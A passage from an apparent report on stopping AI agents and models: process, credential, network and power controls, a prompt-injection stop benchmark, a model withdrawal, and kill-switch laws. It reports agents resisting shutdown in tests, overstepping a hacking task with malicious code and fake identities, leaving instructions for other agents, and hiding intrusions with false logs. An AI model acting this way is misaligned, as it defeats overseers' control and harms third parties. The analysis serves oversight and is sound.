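Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw, released within days, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, but two of her messages match these phrases except for capitalization. The program compares the whole message with its list, so the command no longer depends on the model's judgement, though it still depends on the chat app and the network. The user also has to type a phrase on the list, which a button would make unnecessary, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the examples in the notes.

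### A payment agent that has to stop

To compare the outside stops, suppose a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices. It runs on an office server and sends the bank ten payments a minute. It has also started a sub-agent, a second agent that works for it. The sub-agent runs on a rented cloud machine, has its own bank credential and pays two foreign suppliers a minute.

At 2 p.m. an employee notices that some of the money is going to a fraudster. The bank is processing three requests from the main agent and has accepted 40 more for release at 5 p.m. Another 200 invoices are waiting in a queue that both agents draw from.

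The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim guidance on agentic AI security on 20 August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately at any time, and warns that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. It also advises repeating critical instructions during long tasks, in case compaction removes them, but not relying on instructions alone.

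### Ending the process

The quickest way to stop an agent is often to have the computer's operating system close the agent's program. This requires no action by the model, so it doesn't matter how full the context window is. But someone has to be able to reach the computer, which Yue could not do from her phone. The agent must also be unable to control the mechanism, since some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

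The employee closes the main agent's program at 2:00. The program sends no more payments, but the bank continues to process the three requests it already has. The program can no longer record whether those requests succeeded, and it may send them again if someone restarts it. If each request has a unique reference number, the bank can recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice.

The sub-agent doesn't need the main program and keeps paying. At two payments a minute, it would empty the queue by 3:40.

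A closed program may also start again, because servers often run a supervisor that restarts any program that closes unexpectedly. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, which describes a later version than the one Yue used, unfinished sub-agents can resume after a restart, even if the program closed too abruptly to record the interruption. They resume only if the original user still has permission, and work that someone ended with an explicit stop command stays stopped. Someone who closes OpenClaw in a hurry, as Yue did, should check for unfinished work after reopening it. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, has a forced stop with a similar limit. According to its *Sub agents*, a sub-agent stopped this way keeps its stored data and starts again the next time a program calls it.

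### Revoking credentials

At 2:02 the employee has the bank revoke both agents' credentials. Revoking only the main agent's would achieve nothing, because that agent's program is already closed and the sub-agent has its own credentials.

How fast a revocation works depends on how the bank checks credentials. If the bank looks up each credential in a central list, the next request fails. Many systems instead issue digitally signed tokens and accept any token with a valid signature until it expires. If the sub-agent renewed a 15-minute token just before 2:02, it could make another 30 payments.

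Shorter credential lifetimes reduce that number, and the NCSC recommends the shortest that is practical. It also suggests using a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. Shutting down the proxy cuts off every agent behind it at once, even if the credential has not expired.

The NCSC also recommends that each agent have its own identity. If the payment agent had used the employee's login, revoking that login would have locked out the one person trying to cancel the payments.

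### Blocking the network

The employee cuts the cloud machine off from the network at 2:05. The sub-agent has made ten payments since 2:00, and its token is still valid, but it can no longer reach the bank. The block has to cover open connections too, because some firewall rules block only new ones.

A sub-agent's program keeps running after its network is blocked. It may continue to work on local files, or save up requests and send them when the connection returns, so someone should close the program before lifting the block. The block may also cut off the records that show what the agent was doing. Storing logs on another machine as the agent works avoids this.

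Blocking an agent's network connections is easier if it could already reach only a few destinations. The NCSC recommends denying all connections by default and allowing only those on a list. Investigators can also use the list to see where the agent could have sent data.

### Refusing model calls

An agent that gets no answers from its model cannot choose its next action, so it stalls within a step or two. The NCSC includes the link between agent and model among the things an organisation should be able to cut. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it also advises running the agent separately from the model where possible, which makes the link easier to find and cut.

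If all of a company's model calls pass through one gateway, blocking them there stalls every agent, including any that nobody knew about. The employee does this at 2:06, in case either agent has started others elsewhere. The block also halts agents that were working properly, unless the gateway can distinguish agents by identity.

Refusing model calls does not stop a script the agent has already started, because ordinary code runs without a model. A script that pays a list of invoices, for example, would continue to the end of the list. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the loop was inside that command, refusing model calls would not have interrupted it. Revoking credentials would stop some of these scripts, since a payment script still needs a valid bank credential.

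Agents may also switch to another company's model when one company refuses their calls. OpenClaw, for example, lets users list fallback models to try when one is unavailable. The NCSC's strictest level of network restriction combines a locally hosted model with no outside network access. That leaves no outside company able to refuse the calls, so the owner needs a switch between the agent and the local model. Shutting down the servers that run a large commercial model is a bigger task, covered in the next section.

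### Cancelling queued work

By 2:10 neither agent can pay anyone, but the 40 payments scheduled for 5 p.m. would still go out. The bank accepted them before anyone intervened and needs nothing more from the agent. The employee cancels them with a separate login that the revocation did not cover.

The company's queue still contains 190 invoices. The employee puts them on hold instead of deleting them, since most are genuine. The bank may have completed the three requests that were in progress at 2:00, and the sub-agent made ten payments after that. No stop can reverse these payments, so the employee can only ask the bank to recall any that went to the fraudster, along with the fraudulent payments made earlier.

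Cancelling is harder when an agent has started many others. An OpenClaw agent can by default have five active sub-agents, each of which can start its own, down to five levels. If every agent used its full allowance, the first would have 3,905 sub-agents below it. Sending "/stop" in the chat cancels the whole tree and clears the queue. Some commands that other programs can send to OpenClaw cancel less, and one stops the parent but leaves its sub-agents running.

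Commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running even after a stop aimed at the parent task. To help users find what is still running, "/stop" reports how many sub-agents stopped and how many failed to, which is the kind of confirmation a stop channel needs.

### Three days before the alert

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, combined several of these stops in July 2026. It was testing whether agents with internet access could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

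On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so detecting it took far longer than stopping it.

Stopping the agents also could not remove what they had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One agent had posted offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what remained. An agent can therefore leave work for other agents outside any queue its owner controls.

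OpenAI wants to shorten the delay by making shutdown for severe problems fully automatic, with no human decision, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Like a rocket's autonomous termination unit, such a system would not count as an emergency stop, and it could cause false stops. It could act within seconds of an alert, but in AISI's case three days passed before there was an alert.

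### Trading firms met the problem first

In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without checking how many it had already filled. In its 2013 order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 212 small customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

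Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. A stop that required no diagnosis would have helped far more. If the trades came at a steady rate, cutting the firm off after five minutes would have prevented 89 percent of them.

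US exchanges later introduced kill switches that let the exchange refuse a firm's new orders and cancel its open ones, even if the firm's own software fails. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which works like a heartbeat. If a firm's connection drops, the exchange cancels its open orders, so a brief network fault can cause a false stop. The exchange may exempt orders meant to stand for several days. Neither mechanism reverses completed trades, so a firm may be left with shares it did not want, or with only one of two trades meant to balance each other.

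A bank could offer payment agents the same protection by holding scheduled payments whenever an agent stops checking in. Closing the main agent's program at 2:00 would then have held the 40 payments, even if no one remembered them.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

All the outside stops require control over something the agent depends on. When somebody else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner may control nothing the agent depends on except the pages it reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on those pages could halt the agent in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, uses prompt injection, which Schneier warned about, as a defence.

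The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data and looking for security holes in a website. The researchers worded the requests to get past models' safety training. They tested four kinds of stop text on five models, placing the text on the second page each agent visited. Some agents could see images, some had orders to ignore any stop text, and one used a model with its safety training removed.

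Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the stop text. GPT-5.2, for example, stopped in 62 percent of attempts when there was no stop text. The researchers therefore excluded these refusals and counted how many of the remaining agents halted as soon as they reached it. They also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same stop texts.

| Text on the page | Harmful agents that halted, average | Harmless tasks completed |
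|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| AutoGuard, a text chosen by a learning algorithm | 47% | 22% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised against another model | 4% | 48% |

Results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of image-reading agents based on Grok-4.3, but only 16 percent of agents told to ignore stop text. Anyone who runs a malicious agent can add that instruction. The legal warning worked fairly well on GPT-5.2 but almost never on the model without safety training, which AutoGuard halted 39 percent of the time.

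The harm to legitimate agents is a bigger obstacle. If 1,000 agents based on GPT-5.2 visited a site and 10 were malicious, then at the measured rates AutoGuard would halt about five of the malicious agents but also cause around 560 harmless tasks to fail. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk download pages, which would limit the damage.

The halt rates are also best cases, because the researchers made sure that every agent that reached the second page received the text. A real agent might skip the page or cut the text out. Each figure comes from a single run, and the benchmark does not measure whether halting prevented actual harm. Developers are also trying to make agents ignore commands hidden in web pages, and an agent that resists malicious commands better may also resist this stop.

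Website owners could still use such text as an extra defence against agents they cannot otherwise reach, while also refusing suspicious requests at their own servers. For the agent's owner, it does not replace the outside stops, because even a page that halts half the agents that read it cannot revoke a credential, cancel a scheduled payment or stop a script that never reads the page.

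## What would switch off a model running in data centres?

A commercial language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer loads into the memory of many servers. Refusing an agent's calls leaves those servers running. Stopping the model itself means acting somewhere between the customer's login and the building's electricity supply. Feldgoise and colleagues divide this range into "intervention levels", each with one or more owners who can carry out a narrow or broad shutdown. At the network level, an owner can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. At the physical infrastructure level, an owner can shut down anything from a single chip to a whole data centre.

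The table lists seven controls, starting with the customer's login. The times are rough estimates for a well-prepared operator, counted from the moment someone decides to act.

| Control | Who holds it | Time to act | What else stops | How the command travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Seconds | Only the blocked customers' work | Ordinary network |
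| Inference service (the software that runs the model for customers) | Developer or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Every customer's use of that model | Ordinary network |
| Job scheduler | Operator of the cluster | About 30 seconds | Nothing, if the operator picks the right jobs | Ordinary network |
| Network isolation | Operator of the site's network | Seconds to minutes | Every service behind the same link | Ordinary or management network |
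| Baseboard management controllers | Operator of the servers | Seconds | Every program on those servers | Management network |
| Rack power units | Operator of the data centre | Seconds | Every machine in the rack | Management network |
| Emergency power-off button | Anyone in the room | About a second | Everything in the room | Its own wires |

The best control depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, and more coordination between the organisations that control them.

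Deciding whether to stop a model can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI told members of Congress on 2 September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). A prepared operator could use any of the seven controls in less time.

### Stopping the service but not the servers

Providers check each request at a gateway, which passes it to one of the model's running copies. If the provider blocks a customer there, that customer's next request fails. But the model stays in memory, and other customers and the developer's own staff can still use it.

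To stop the model for every customer, the operator can remove it from the gateway's list. New requests then fail, but a copy already writing a long answer may finish it. Closing the programs that hold the weights ends those answers too.

The job scheduler, which assigns programs to servers, can also close those programs. By default, Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, wait 30 seconds for a program to close before ending it by force. A scheduler can also stop a training run, which would continue if only customer access were blocked. Training programs regularly save their progress, so anyone with the saved files and enough chips can continue from the last save.

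### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, a US AI company, withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide on 12 June 2026. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In that statement, dated 12 June, the company said it was removing access to both models but did not say what time the last customer lost access.

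The order covered only some users, but Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so it had to block everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein, calls the result a de facto global shutdown. To cut off only some users, an operator must have already collected the information that identifies them.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so this account of the evidence is Anthropic's. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but disagreed that this justified recalling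 a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Customers noticed at once. The desktop app and the API showed Fable 5 as unavailable, and a writer's software project stopped partway through, according to ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to those.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

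The episode is good evidence that a willing developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts. It did not test the lower controls, because Anthropic described removing access, not switching off hardware. Nothing was working against the shutdown either, as an escaped agent or an intruder might.

### Cutting the network and the power

If the software controls fail or nobody trusts them, the operator can isolate the servers by switching off their network links. The model may continue to compute, but it can't receive requests or send anything out. An engineer doing this remotely should connect over a link that will stay up, because otherwise the first command could lock them out before they finish.

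Isolation is the most urgent step if a person or an agent may be copying the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry that in just over 13 minutes. Two complete copies could leave the building during a 30-minute check of an alert.

Isolating a site is much harder for an outsider. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that authorities would have to reach every company that carries the site's traffic, and that one missed path could leave the site connected.

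A baseboard management controller has its own network port and runs on standby power, so it can switch off a server whose main processor has hung. An operator can use it to request an orderly shutdown, which depends on the server's operating system, or to force the power off, which is the appropriate option in an emergency. The controllers are also a target for attackers, and one widely used make was found to have a login flaw.

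Rack power units supply whole racks. Some can switch their outlets remotely, while others only measure the current, so the operator needs to know which kind is installed. Redundant supplies make a rack harder to switch off. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes a rack that has four power shelves and keeps running if two of them fail, so the operator has to switch off all four.

The emergency power-off button is usually on a wall near the exit of the server room. Pressing it trips the breakers that feed the room and disconnects the backup batteries. It works without a network or password, but someone must be there to press it, and a large site may have many server rooms. Some sites have no such button.

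Some emergency stop buttons shut down the room when their circuit loses current, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. Others need current to trip the breaker and can fail unnoticed.

The button also stops every other customer's work and often the cooling, and it can damage files that programs are writing. Staff may therefore hesitate to press it. Working controls at the server and rack levels give them something less drastic to try first.

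### The management network that large clusters already have

Large clusters of AI chips usually have a separate management network, built for repairs and restarts, which can also serve as a stop channel. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips, publishes reference designs for customers who build such clusters. Its design for the Rubin generation, dated 20 April 2026, scales to 1,152 systems with eight chips each, or 9,216 chips (NVIDIA, 2026).

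| Network | Link speed | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 800 Gb/s | Data passing between the AI chips |
| Storage and in-band management | 400 Gb/s | Files, user logins and scheduler commands |
| Out-of-band management | 1 Gb/s | Commands to management controllers, switches and power units |

The management links are slow by comparison, but stop commands are small. If switching off one system took 10 kilobytes of messages, switching off all 1,152 would take less than 12 megabytes. A single 1-gigabit link could carry that in about a tenth of a second, which is less time than the controllers would need to act.

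In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the same design, the management network connects to the controllers in every server, the network switches, and the racks' power shelves and power units. Ordinary users can't access it. It has its own connections to the outside, so engineers can get in when the main route has failed. The traffic between the AI chips, by far the heaviest in the cluster, runs on different equipment, so it can't crowd out a stop command.

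NVIDIA describes the management network as physically and logically isolated, but says in the same chapter that storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic use separate virtual networks on shared physical equipment. The design includes a pair of top-level switches for management, so the two descriptions may apply to different parts of the route. A buyer should ask which switches a power-off command passes through.

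NVIDIA's earlier designs use some of the same equipment for management and other traffic. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for its GB200 racks, the management switches in each section of the cluster connect to the same pair of larger switches as the servers and the storage. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for its B300 systems likewise puts in-band and management traffic on one physical network, separated only virtually. If a flood of traffic or a faulty update disabled the shared switches, engineers could lose the servers and the means of switching them off at the same time, much as Rogers did in 2022.

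The management software can also make a shutdown depend on the ordinary network. In the GB200 design, a "power off" command from that software reaches the management controllers through a gateway on the ordinary (in-band) network. An operator can avoid this by connecting a computer directly to the management network, if someone has set up the login and stored the addresses beforehand.

NVIDIA encourages customers to give the management network its own outside connection, but does not supply one. Without it, a remote engineer has to come in through the same connection as everyone else.

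Finally, cutting a rack's electricity supply can make the stop harder to confirm. In the GB300 racks that NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes, the management switches draw power from the same supply as the servers, so cutting it also turns off the switches that would report the result. The operator then has to confirm the stop some other way, such as by reading an electricity meter outside the rack, because a lack of response could also mean that only the management switches have failed.

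### Backup power and automatic failover

Data centres have equipment to keep them running through faults, and a deliberate shutdown can look exactly like a fault. When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost immediately, and diesel generators typically start within a minute or so. The site can then run until its fuel runs out, or longer if tankers deliver more.

Cutting grid power is therefore a poor way to stop a model. Colgan and colleagues place it last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They report that backup power kept data centres running when two recent events cut their grid connection. The emergency power-off button and the rack power units avoid this problem because they act between the backup supply and the servers.

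Failover software keeps the service running when a region shuts down, much as generators keep a building running when the grid fails. Suppose a model runs in five regions, each at 60 percent of capacity, so the total load equals three full regions. If an operator switches off one region, the gateway sends its requests to the other four, which then run at 75 percent. If the operator switches off a second, the remaining three run at 100 percent, and customers may still notice nothing. The service has to turn requests away only after the third shutdown, and the model keeps running until the operator has switched off all five.

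Schedulers can also undo a shutdown within one building. If an operator has set Kubernetes to keep 100 copies of a program running and ten disappear, Kubernetes starts ten more wherever it finds room. By default, Slurm puts a batch job back in the queue when its server fails. NVIDIA's cluster management software includes "automated failure handling", which is useful in normal operation.

Before removing the machines, the operator should therefore set the required number of copies to zero in every region and hold the queued jobs, so that the software does not start replacements. If an intruder or an agent may control the scheduler, the operator instead has to cut power or network links in all regions at nearly the same time.

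A server may also restart when its power returns, because many operators choose that setting to shorten outages. Operators can prevent this by setting servers to stay off until someone starts them, as factory machines do after an emergency stop.

### One data centre or every copy

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. Data centres stay in one place, and their operators can switch them off. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they see no technological hurdle to controls at this level, including kill switches for chips.

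Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, similarly told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a cut-off at a single site is probably "technically trivial" and could mean unplugging a cable. He called a global cut-off almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues also expect that a system would be very difficult to shut down once it had spread to personal computers, and are unsure whether it would be feasible at all. The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone knows where all the copies are and can get their operators to act than about whether switches work.

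The easiest case is a model running in several regions that one company operates. The company has a list of its sites and can send one command to all of them. The main danger is that the company misses a site or that failover restores one.

Copies in customers' own clouds are harder to stop, because the developer may have no control over the hardware. In an invented case from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and hides this from the firm by sending it false logs. The developer cannot stop the agent, because the licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control. The data centre's operator could cut the power, but may not know which machines to shut off, or may refuse without a court order.

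Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run one to be smaller, more numerous and less visible. One of NVIDIA's Rubin systems has 2,304 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. An operator could switch off 1,151 of the 1,152 systems in the reference design and still leave the model running.

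Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Barnett and colleagues write that preventing the use of such weights becomes very challenging, and they propose limiting the release of high-risk models instead. They rate that measure as technically ready, since it only requires a developer not to publish, but it does not affect models that are already public.

A stop built into the chips could reach copies in unknown places. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each blocking essential functions unless it has recently received permission. The paper explains that the design relies on permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hidden chips with no internet connection. Each circuit produces a fresh number, and the authority that grants permission uses a secret key to turn it into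 a licence. An old licence does not work, just as an old answer does not work in Spot's check-ins.

Choosing the length of the licence involves the same trade-off as choosing the interval of a heartbeat. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that a message might have to arrive every minute. A dangerous model would then stop within a minute of the authority withholding permission, but a two-minute fault at the authority would stop every chip that depended on it. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues put controls built into hardware in their lowest readiness category, for technologies without a working prototype. Chips already in use would also lack the necessary circuits.

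Agents that can switch between companies' models are harder still to stop this way. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today for *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that the program around a model can be as short as 20 to 30 lines and run anywhere. He concluded that only shutting down the internet would guarantee a stop. Blocking an agent's calls can still help without guaranteeing a stop, because the agent needs a model on some computer and each provider that refuses leaves it with fewer options.

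### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent services

The more organisations rely on a model, the more harm its shutdown can do. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that losing a model could disrupt work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that British customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning in June 2026 because of an order from a foreign government.

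Switching off a model can disrupt organisations that have done nothing wrong, and the operator who presses the button may not know that they exist. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes can go back to reading them, though more slowly. A hospital that has let the model schedule its operating theatres may have no staff left who know how to do it by hand. A utility that uses the model to plan repairs can wait a day, but probably not during a storm.

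One answer is to exempt essential users, as the government did when it restored Mythos 5 to infrastructure providers first. That exemption took two weeks, including talks with the government, so it is a poor guide to how long the technical work takes. An exemption makes sense when the danger comes from other users, but not when it comes from the model itself, because the exempt copies would keep running.

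Moving essential users to a different model works in both cases. Anthropic's customers could do this in June because the order did not affect its other models. The replacement has to be ready and tested in advance, and it should not depend on the same servers or gateway as the model being stopped. Hospitals and utilities also need a way to work without any model, in case a shutdown covers a whole data centre.

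This kind of preparation also makes it easier to decide to shut a model down. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because of what a shutdown would cost them. If customers can use another model for a day, a mistaken shutdown costs the operator less, so it has less reason to wait until it is certain that one is needed.

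## What do laws and standards require of the stop channel?

Engineering standards for machines, chemical plants and reactors generally require an emergency stop that people can still reach when the rest of the system is failing. Laws and bills on AI mostly require only that a stop exists, a requirement that even a stop icon on a web page that will not load would meet. California may soon go further.

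### Machines

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to meet a minimum reliability, performance level c, which allows one to three dangerous failures per million hours, or one every 38 to 114 years. It does not require separate wires, so a designer can meet that level with a relay loop or with safety messages on a shared network. If workers carry handheld controls, the machine also needs a fixed stop button, and workers must be able to tell an active handheld control from an inactive one.

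The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 allowed only hardwired electromechanical parts in a category 0 emergency stop, which cuts power immediately, and ruled out any dependence on electronic logic or a communications network. The 2005 edition dropped that rule. The 2016 edition in effect requires a heartbeat for wireless controls, with a time limit that designers set through a risk assessment.

These standards are voluntary, but manufacturers often follow them to show that they comply with EU law. On 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January), the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. The main exceptions are hand-held machines and those on which a stop button would not reduce the risk.

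The regulation also requires that the failure of a wireless connection not create a hazard, and that a remote-controlled vehicle stop if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference, a requirement the old directive did not state explicitly. A machine must stop "as quickly as possible" without creating additional risks, but the regulation doesn't give a specific stopping time.

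### Chemical plants, reactors and weapons

IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, comes closest to requiring a separate stop channel. The safety system must be separate enough that a failure in the ordinary control system cannot compromise it, unless the control system meets the same safety standard. IEC 61511 also calls for a manual stop, such as a button, that operates the shutdown valves without going through the safety controller, though a plant's own safety specification can waive this requirement. A button wired this way would still have worked at the plant where the Triton malware took over the safety controllers.

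The standard requires engineers to work out a response time for each hazard. Suppose a vessel would burst 60 seconds after a cooling failure, the sensors need 10 seconds to detect the failure, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. That leaves at most 30 seconds to decide to stop and deliver the command. The standard also requires engineers to calculate how often to test the system and to keep to that schedule.

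IEEE 603, the American standard for reactor safety systems, requires duplicate safety channels to be independent of each other, and safety systems to be independent of everything else in the plant. Operators must be able to start a shutdown from the control room with few actions and as little equipment as possible. Once a shutdown starts, it must run to completion. The NRC's rules make the 1991 edition binding on newer plants, while older ones may follow earlier requirements. The older relay-based scram buttons described earlier follow the same principles.

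The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is less specific. Its January 2023 version requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. Tests must be realistic and include an adversary's countermeasures, which might involve jamming. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The weapon can break off without a working link, but the directive does not require a separate path for a human's command to deactivate it.

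### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not mention the path between the stop button and the system. A provider might try to comply by putting an icon on the same web page that customers use, where a flood of traffic could make it unreachable. Article 15 could rule this out, since it requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults and attacks and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. But it does not specifically apply those plans to the stop function, so much will depend on the technical standards that support the Act.

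The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The general-purpose models behind chatbots are not high-risk in themselves, so Article 14 applies to them only when someone builds them into a high-risk system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

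Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill with a more direct rule in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that, during a test, an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that breach and to the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government had to use an export law.

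The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

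- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- end all users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not require the stop command to travel separately from customers' traffic or to work during a flood of traffic. It sets no response time and does not require companies to test the stop before an emergency. The department could add such requirements in its rule, which it would have to revisit every year, but the bill names only two things the department must consider: a graduated range of measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Standards for how to carry out a shutdown would be voluntary and could appear three months after the rule.

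Another clause weakens the duty to keep the stop working. A "technical defect" that puts a company in breach is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company that never tests its stop and discovers a fault only in an emergency could repair it within 30 days and pay no penalty for the failure.

The bill is more thorough about what happens after a government order. If the department finds that a serious incident has occurred, it can order a company to take any of the four actions or another proportionate step. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, inspection or other evidence. These rules cover confirmation, the last of the four parts of a stop channel. The company must confirm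 "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline for the shutdown.

An appeal would not delay a shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company earning more than that from the model would lose less money by paying the fine than by switching the model off. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and the company could not simply keep paying to defy a court order.

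### Incidents the bill may miss

The bill defines four kinds of incident that can lead to an order: interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Loss of control includes a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so an order can be issued before anyone is hurt.

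The bill covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) likewise notes that the mechanism would not stop a product in testing. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agent entered a real company's systems, but the bill does not settle the question. The bill also may not cover the June withdrawal. Anthropic described the concern as being that users could get round a model's safeguards, which does not clearly match any of the four kinds of incident.

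As of 26 November, the bill, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### A switch that only the company controls

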